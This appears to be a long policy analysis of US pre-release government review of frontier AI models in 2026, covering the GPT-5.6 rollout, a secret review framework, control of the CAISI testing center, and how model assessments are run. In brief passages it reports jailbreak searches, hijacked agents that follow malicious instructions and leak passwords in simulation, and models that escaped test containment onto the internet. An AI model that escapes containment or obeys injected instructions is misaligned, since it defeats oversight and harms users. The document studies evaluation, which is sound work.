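OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened a limited preview of three models to customers with government clearance: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. Altman put it more bluntly to his staff, telling them the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security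 concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

The reasons for the request came from unnamed sources. One told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* adds that the delay would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

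OpenAI's results partly support the comparison with Mythos. On ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had alarmed Washington in April, while using only about a third as much output. But when OpenAI tested Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack without producing a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore rates the model "High" for cybersecurity, below the "Critical" level of the company's internal risk scale.

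OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks. The two sides' statements are compatible, because a model can match Mythos Preview, fall short of "Critical" and have strong safeguards.

CAISI ran further tests during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). By 7 July, 12 days after the request became public, the company had what a source called a green light. The models went on general release on 9 July.

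The center thus had a clearer role than in the Fable 5 dispute, and the developer's experts were available during its work. Its findings are still unknown because the administration had stopped it from publishing model assessments. No official has publicly said what standard the model had to meet or whether OpenAI had to change anything. The quick approval is consistent with careful tests that found nothing alarming, but also with a decision that officials made on other grounds.

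The sequence also differed from the one in the order, under which the government examines a model before trusted partners get it. With GPT-5.6, selected customers were already using the model while CAISI tested it. A serious flaw would have reached them before the testers could report it, although releasing a model to a small group of known customers is much less risky than releasing it to the general public.

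### Later releases

Google disclosed on 21 July that it had also given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There is less evidence about the most capable models released since then.

*OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the rollout began on 3 September. It resembles the treatment of GPT-5.6, but companies also stage releases for their own reasons, and it is unclear whether the government asked for this one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluations by UK AISI. American agencies were reviewing new models in September, so UK AISI temporarily lost access to them. Astra may well have been one of them, though there seems to be no public confirmation.

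Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have disclosed whether Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, went through the review.

### The unpublished framework

The administration completed the framework for the voluntary review by its August deadline and decided not to publish it. On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Outsiders know its contents mainly from people briefed on those meetings.

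According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security storage with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees have limited access. Officials from several offices conduct the review, so no single body is accountable for the result.

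Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, because safeguards may change late in development. But a bad result would then arrive when a company has a launch planned and the least time to fix the model.

Models with downloadable weights are exempt from the review, but some of their developers are still unhappy. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports a concern that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exemption also means the review doesn't cover the Chinese open models that worry Washington most.

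### The lawsuit and the October refusal

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and BIS.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the review's procedure, participants and legal basis, but not for the classified benchmark. It cites a White House official who told reporters in August that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The organisation argues that secret rules prevent the usual checks from working, because courts cannot review actions they cannot identify and excluded companies cannot find out why they were excluded.

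The first documents arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. The parties then reached an agreement under which Protect Democracy narrowed its request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the remaining records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal:

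| Records | Dates | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, seven pages | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order with discussion of legal authority, seven pages | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

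The government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is easy to believe for the benchmark, because attackers could learn what to attempt from published test tasks, and developers could train their models to do well on those tasks, which would make the scores meaningless. The trusted partners' names come from companies' confidential customer lists, and hostile hackers might also learn from a public list who has the model.

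The case for hiding the whole framework is weaker. Officials could black out technical details and still publish who reviews a model, what they must decide and how a developer can respond. The national security exemption also applies only to classified information, and in August the official had described the framework as unclassified. Either that remark was careless or someone classified the document, or part of it, later. No court seems to have ruled on the refusal yet.

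The index's first message about trusted partners is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were already vetting partners while they wrote the rules. The last is dated two weeks after Astra's launch, so the practice continued after the GPT-5.6 episode.

### Is it licensing in practice?

Critics with very different politics have called the arrangement a licensing system. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "de facto licensing" and warned that it could become more burdensome than Biden's policy. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the argument most fully. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous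 model, but objects that the president now decides who may release what without a statute, and that the controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every other developer.

The White House rejects this. Speaking to Axios about GPT-5.6, an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The order supports that reply, since it creates no penalty for a developer that stays out. OpenAI also presented its cooperation as a choice, a short-term step towards broader availability, but objected to making such a process the "long-term default".

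No leading American developer seems to have declined the review and released a closed model anyway, which would be the best test of whether the review is voluntary. According to a source cited by Tom's Hardware, the US government had cautioned OpenAI against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval. OpenAI's request became public 13 days after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's best models off the market, and Lutnick was involved in both cases. A company can legally refuse the review, but it would be reckless to assume that refusing would have no consequences.

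However, the Anthropic case is weaker evidence than critics suggest, because officials had reportedly tested and approved Fable 5 before the Commerce Department restricted it. A developer that cooperates therefore lacks one of the main benefits of a license, some assurance that it may sell the product until the authorities show cause to stop it.

"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted a general release, but the government decided which customers could have the model first, and OpenAI sold it more widely after officials were satisfied. It is uncertain whether the same holds for later models, because outsiders cannot tell a company that is waiting for clearance from one that is staging its own launch.

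### Contesting a secret benchmark

A developer cannot effectively contest a score on a benchmark it cannot see. Suppose the NSA finds that a model completed 12 of 20 attack tasks and designates the model as covered. To challenge that result, the developer would need to know whether the tasks resembled real attacks, how much help the testers gave the model and how older models scored on the same tasks. The developer's own tests may suggest a different conclusion, but the government can always reply that its benchmark measured something else.

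The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a company has no right to see them. Under another clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that Europe's criteria for classifying AI systems by risk, by contrast, are public. A company there can at least argue about whether it meets them.

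Tests can be kept secret and still be open to fair challenge. Officials could show the tasks to a few of the developer's employees with security clearances, or have a second team, uninvolved in the first result, repeat the tests. OpenAI's experts in Washington may have had some opportunity to challenge the result, but only because officials allowed it.

The administration says the review is voluntary, which makes an appeal even harder. A company that wants to sue normally has to identify a government decision to challenge. If officials ask for a delay and later drop the request, they can say that they never made a decision and that the company held back its own product.

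## Who controls the US testing center, 2025 to 2026

No statute protects CAISI, so the administration can change its leadership, its publishing and its chain of command by instruction alone. The first change came in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the center's name and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The changes of 2026 went further, and the evidence for them is uneven:

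| 2026 | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Chris Fall replaces Collin Burns as director | Commerce announced Fall's selection; unnamed sources describe the White House's role |
| May | Commerce removes a web section on its testing agreements | Press report; no official explanation |
| June | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model reports | Unnamed sources; no published order |
| July | Fall resigns | Commerce confirmed it |
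| October | White House plans to take over three senior officials | Unnamed White House and Commerce officials |
| November | Staff reportedly answer to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

### Two directors in three months

The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday in April and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration over military use of its models.

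The Commerce Department gave a milder account that didn't mention the White House. It said the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

It was reasonable to worry that Burns, a recent Anthropic employee, might favour the company, since the head of CAISI oversees tests of its models and its competitors'. But agencies can handle that problem by keeping an official out of decisions about a former employer. If the White House really objected to Burns because Anthropic had quarrelled with the president, it was choosing the head of CAISI based on presumed sympathies in a dispute that CAISI might have to help settle.

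Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, less than three weeks after Fable 5 became publicly available again. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April announcement had called him simply "the next Director". Ro Khanna, a senior House Democrat, later wrote in a letter that the White House had reportedly ousted Fall too. The evidence for this is thin, and the same letter says that Fall resigned.

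Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director of CAISI. In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent replacement within weeks. On 8 November CAISI still had none, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Raman runs the center alongside the rest of NIST, which leaves him little time to fight for an unwelcome finding, and any permanent successor will know how long Burns held the job.

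### The halt to public reports

On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The Journal's unnamed sources described the halt as a pause while the administration implemented the executive order of 2 June. They linked it to growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

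No official seems to have published the instruction. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the halt, telling the Journal only that numerous agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. Members of both parties treated the halt as real. In a letter on 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In an August letter, Khanna asked Lutnick for the specific justification and requested a reply by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Lutnick does not appear to have answered publicly.

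The Commerce Department had made a smaller retreat from openness a month earlier. In early May it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Axios reported. Later that month it removed the section of its website describing them, according to Transformer. There is no sign that the agreements lapsed.

On 17 July, more than five weeks after CAISI's reported halt in publishing, NIST released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI's joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also appeared that month. The Associated Press's November statement that CAISI had stopped publishing its research may be fair for the autumn, but it is too broad for the summer. Either the instruction to stop publishing never covered Chinese models or officials made exceptions for them.

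CAISI's full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also includes results on American models as comparisons. On ExploitBench, where models try to exploit known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1 and GLM-5.2 21.4. CAISI ran the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. It published these results during the supposed silence, even though Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release.

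The halt therefore seems to have applied to reports about American models in their own right. It may have stopped few existing ones, because the center's earlier stand-alone reports also seem to have concerned Chinese models:

- DeepSeek's models in September 2025 (NIST (2025))
- Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*)
- DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 (NIST)

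The timing still mattered because CAISI had just agreed to test more American models before release, and the public has not seen those findings. The companies don't seem to publish them either. Transformer found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's published documents on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 list multiple vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI.

Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models have stopped covering Chinese Communist Party narratives. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading narratives of this kind as American models did. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on the subject, although the administration had directed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to research it and publish "as appropriate". No official seems to have explained the omission, so it is unclear whether it reflects the halt, a staff shortage or a change in policy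 towards China.

### Publishing only on rivals

After June, CAISI was in a position similar to that of a food safety agency that publishes inspection reports only on imported meat. Such an agency could get every result right and still give shoppers a false idea of domestic meat.

The GLM-5.2 report itself treats the Chinese developer fairly, which suggests that CAISI was not simply trying to make a rival look bad. CAISI found that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could trick the model into following an attacker's instructions hidden in an email or document. It judged GLM-5.2 probably more resistant to such attacks than other downloadable models. On mathematics tests, CAISI used the developer's recommended prompt, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower. It also checked its set-up by reproducing two of the developer's results.

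But in that report, American models serve mainly as the standard that GLM-5.2 fails to reach. Readers learn that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive biology questions than the American models do, but get no comparable account of where the American safeguards fail. An American company in a deployment dispute needs that information about its competitors. When Commerce restricted Fable 5, the main technical argument was about whether other models could do the same things. A series of public reports using the same tests on each American model would have given both sides a starting point that neither had produced for the dispute.

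The imbalance could have innocent explanations. CAISI can download a Chinese model's weights and test it without permission, but American developers voluntarily give it access to unreleased models and might stop if CAISI published embarrassing results. Companies keep giving UK AISI access and publish some of its findings themselves, which suggests that this risk is manageable.

Selective publication still impairs CAISI's neutrality. NIST says the center's mandate includes ensuring American "dominance" of international AI standards, so a Chinese developer already has grounds for suspicion. An American developer cannot check whether CAISI held competitors to the same standard, and CAISI cannot easily prove that it did.

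### The case for secrecy

The security argument is more persuasive for a new American model than for a Chinese one that is already online. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and look for its weaknesses. The government's testers may be the only outsiders who know a working jailbreak for an unreleased closed model, and publishing it would help attackers before the developer could fix it. Test results can also expose flaws in other companies' products. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Mythos found more than 10,000 zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, across the major operating systems and browsers. Publishing the details of even one could be dangerous until the software's maker released a fix.

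However, a developer can fix a closed model for all its users at once, whereas nobody can recall the copies of a downloadable one. In July CAISI published its finding that GLM-5.2 had never refused to help in ten exploit-development tasks, which is useful information for a criminal choosing a model. The administration evidently does not consider every finding of this kind too dangerous to publish.

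CAISI has also already published test results without the dangerous details. Its report on GLM-5.2 describes how the model responded to 30 malicious cyber requests in one test but leaves out the requests. The center could do the same for American models, and could follow the usual practice in software security of telling the maker first and publishing after a fix. Some results would still have to stay secret, particularly if a test relied on methods that intelligence agencies use. That justifies redactions and delays much more than it justifies publishing nothing about a whole country's models.

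National security officials make a separate argument about competence, telling reporters that intelligence agencies, not civilian standards bodies, must evaluate models with Mythos's offensive skills. They have a point, because the NSA knows how skilled attackers work and what they already have, and can judge whether a model's output would give them anything new. CAISI's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations. Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish, also praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and proposed that the two work together.

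But an agency that both uses a powerful hacking tool and rates its danger has a stake in who else is allowed to have it, and the NSA may be in that position. Mitchell mentions an Axios report that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April, while its parent department, the Pentagon, was calling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### Reporting to the White House

CAISI formally answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, but the White House seems to have helped run it since about April. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, to manage CAISI with him. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the story by The Information that reported this claim. If the claim is true, it helps explain how Cairncross, who had no formal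 authority over the Commerce Department, could tell CAISI to stop publishing.

The same story, dated 12 October, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Neither Reuters nor The Information named the three. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

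In November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story did not identify. The former officials asked for anonymity to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The two stories differ slightly but support each other, and neither establishes that the three officials moved.

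The plan had an advantage for CAISI because testers who work near the decision-makers are harder to leave out than CAISI's were in the Fable 5 dispute. Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that it might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

Voters can also hold a president, but not a laboratory, responsible for a bad decision about a model. That is a good argument for political control of the decision, but not of the test results. Congress and the public can judge a decision only if they can find out what the testers reported beforehand. An informal reporting line makes this harder because it may leave no order or memo for Congress to request. It would also have put senior testers under the heads of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the same conflict they already faced under Lutnick.

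Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The Fable 5 case suggests that the center could also face pressure for findings that justify a restriction. No public account describes a finding altered for either purpose. That lack of examples is only mildly reassuring while the center publishes nothing about American models, because outsiders have no original to compare with the official version.

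### Money and staff

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer reports about $15 million for 2026, which includes half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund that the center is spreading over two years. Once the loan runs out, CAISI's funding will return to $10 million a year unless Congress increases it.

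There seems to be no public headcount for CAISI. It probably has a few dozen staff, since UK AISI had more than three times as many in July. The Associated Press mentions departures but doesn't say how many. Transformer says the center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

Even good researchers need expensive computing power to test models. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, repeating OpenAI's 700,000-hour search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 alone would cost $1.4 million, or about a seventh of CAISI's regular annual budget. In June, Anthropic promised to supply computing power for government tests, which would ease the problem but make the testers depend on a company whose models they test.

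OpenAI has asked for a stronger CAISI, first in the week before the publication halt and again by August. Developers have an interest in this because they can argue about methods more easily with a technical agency than with a cabinet secretary.

### The contest over who tests

The changes at CAISI were part of a larger struggle between agencies. In May, ONCD proposed a large center for evaluating AI models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies. Commerce officials opposed it, according to Washington Post reporting that MEXC reposted. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, reports that one person called the argument a "knife fight".

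The order of 2 June did not create that center, but it gave the classified benchmark to agencies other than CAISI. The Wall Street Journal called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross. Some officials complained that it assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. One member of that group, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, was poorly equipped for the work. The administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

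The winners soon came into conflict. Sources told Axios that by mid-June Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokeswoman said Cairncross and Bessent were working closely together. Lutnick gained influence at the same time by signing the controls on Anthropic. The Commerce Department was therefore gaining power in AI policy while its testing center was losing its ability to speak publicly.

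In October the intelligence agencies got a leading role after all. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Three other officials lead it with him. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its power therefore depends on the president's support, much like CAISI's.

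Political appointees were no more secure in their jobs than the testers. Susie Wiles, who had coordinated the agencies' work on AI for eight months, is no longer White House chief of staff, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. Cyber Director Cairncross's departure became public on 19 November. Axios reported that he wanted to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before January, when Democrats take over the Senate. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) adds that Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, had reportedly pushed for the change.

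The acting replacement is Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. If the October plan still stands, CAISI's senior officials will report partly to someone from the department that blacklisted Anthropic.

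## How fast an assessment can be made: DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Even a testing body that nobody can overrule needs time to reach a finding. Officials had about a day between Amazon's warning about Fable 5 and the order that took it offline. CAISI's fastest published assessments of leading models, those of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out about a week after the models did, and neither included a dedicated test of safeguards. The center's reports on Chinese models show what testers managed in different periods:

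| Model | Release | Assessment published | Gap | What the testers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | One exploit benchmark and one simulated network attack |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 days | Nine capability benchmarks in five domains, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days | Nine capability benchmarks, agent hijacking, safeguards in cyber and biology |
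| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Eight capability benchmarks, censorship in four languages |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Six weeks to eight months | 19 benchmarks, including security and party narratives |

The gaps overstate the time spent on testing, because they include any delay before the work began and the time taken for approval. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 8 July, nine days before publication. The report gives the developer's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day it was published.

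### A week with Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A warning about the model would be most useful before that deadline. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before it.

It rests on two tests. On ExploitBench, the benchmark built on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent across 41 flaws. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest downloadable model at cyber tasks, scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

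The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

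One success is enough to support that conclusion, but ten attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often the model would succeed. With one success in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The two best models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, a difference too small to rank them.

UK AISI and CAISI disclosed other limits. They could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber skill comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the estimates for the other models. The simulated network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers deliberately left open.

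Their finding on safeguards needs more caution than they gave it. They reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. But they ran the American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off to measure capability, so the assessment can't show whether the American models on sale would have refused the same tasks. CAISI did make that comparison in the slower GLM-5.2 report, where it tested models with their public safeguards in place on ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter cut it off.

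*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by another evaluator, Irregular, supports the main result. It describes a set of long attack scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Kimi K3 now solves some of them, but the strongest closed models are still better at sustaining a long operation.

But the week was too short to find everything that mattered. The July assessment had not examined whether Kimi K3 would stay inside a test environment. In August, the model escaped one during third-party testing and reached the open internet, according to Ro Khanna's letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. Moonshot had released the weights by then, TechInformed reported.

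### DeepSeek and the charge of bias

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in autumn 2025 covered much more ground. The center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

- In software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1.
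- One American model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks at 35 percent lower average cost. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini.
- When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

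Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented this as a national victory. He called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and warned that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

Critics took him at his word. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes uncensored models, so he has a stake in the argument. He objected that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware, and that it had not clearly distinguished sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China from running the weights on one's own computer. He also complained that CAISI had used private benchmarks, compared DeepSeek with no other open models, and tested only Chinese models for national bias. MeriTalk noted that CAISI had also left out xAI's Grok, which has produced misinformation and hateful language.

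Some of Hartford's criticism is wrong. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open. He is right that a model running locally sends nothing to China by itself, but that does not rebut the finding on hijacking. An agent with email access can send out passwords wherever its weights are running, and CAISI's hijacked agents did so in simulation.

His complaint about one-sided bias testing is stronger. Without a matching test for American narratives, CAISI's fourfold difference in party narratives cannot show which models are more biased overall. The ratio also doesn't show how common the behaviour is. NIST reported that in CAISI's later test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and only 7 percent in English.

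CAISI partly answered the charge of bias in its next DeepSeek evaluation, of V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) stated that it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand and had not picked them for their results. V4 Pro looked about as good as American models two months older on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, but on CAISI's it matched GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI also published a result awkward for American companies, finding that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor, on five of seven benchmarks.

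Fixing the tests in advance prevents cherry-picking afterwards, but an agency can still commit to tests that it expects to favour one side. Outsiders also cannot check the private tests, which affect the result. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Their scores on the public SWE-Bench Verified were closer, at 74 and 81 percent. The private test may well be the better measure, since developers cannot train their models on it, but readers have to trust CAISI to report the score accurately.

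Measurements by other groups are a better defense of CAISI's eight-month estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4 Pro performed about as well on short cyber tasks as a closed model five months older, but worse on The Last Ones than a model seven months older. CAISI's estimate is on the high side but not unusual.

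The Decoder suspected CAISI of having a political agenda. It objected that CAISI showed a widening gap while independent measurements showed a steady one. But CAISI's text describes a fairly steady American lead of about eight months. The charge of bias seems to apply more to Lutnick's presentation and CAISI's choice of what to test than to the measurements.

The center faces political demands from several sources. An article in Just Security cited CAISI's jailbreaking results to argue against Chinese models, and Khanna complained when the center stopped reporting on party narratives.

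### The steps of an assessment

An assessment has roughly six steps: access, setup, elicitation, repeated runs, comparison and review. Preparation can shorten some of them a great deal.

Anyone can download published weights, but access to a closed model depends on its developer. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now get days of access instead of weeks. Testers often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit, so extra staff would not speed up their work. An agreement signed in advance, with computing capacity reserved for testers, would remove most of this delay. But companies give access voluntarily, and the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side".

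Setup means getting the model to run properly inside a sealed test environment. Standard software shortens setup because testers can reuse the same tasks and tools for each new model. They still have to check for mistakes, which CAISI did for V4 Pro by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Rushing containment is risky. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face on their own during safety testing in July 2026.

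Elicitation means trying different prompts, tools and budgets to get a model's best performance. It is probably the hardest step to speed up, because people have to work out why a model failed before they can help it succeed. UK AISI did no special elicitation for the open models and acknowledged that it had probably underestimated them slightly. When a model stalled on The Last Ones, the institute could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. In a dispute, weak elicitation favours the developer because it makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

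Evaluators can run most of the repeated attempts in parallel. UK AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, or 350 attempts per model, and ten attempts at an attack called The Last Ones. A full run of that attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten cost less than $1,000. UK AISI has also released optstop, a tool that stops testing on a task once the estimate is precise enough.

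Harder tests are much more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that building a benchmark from unpublished software flaws would require buying them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

Comparison gains the most from preparation. The Kimi K3 testers already had results for other models on The Last Ones, so they could interpret the new score immediately. CAISI also uses a statistical method from school examinations, item response theory, to place models on one scale. Each model has a skill level θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

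σ(θ − δ),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose skill equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On the scale in CAISI's Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model with that lead would solve the same task about 91 percent of the time.

Once many models have attempted the tasks, testers know roughly how hard each task is and can estimate a new model's skill using fewer of them. CAISI used this method to estimate V4 Pro's score on a set of hacking challenges from a subset of them. The method assumes that skill runs along a single scale, so it could mislead testers about a model with one unusual strength, and that strength may be what a government is worried about.

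Old scores are useful only if the test conditions match and the tests still distinguish between strong models. CAISI's own report gives GLM-5.2 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, but the joint assessment published six days later gives it 24 percent, and neither document explains the difference. In the GLM-5.2 report, all five models scored 95 percent or more on all three mathematics tests, so those tests are of little use for ranking them. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios there is "a crisis in benchmarking".

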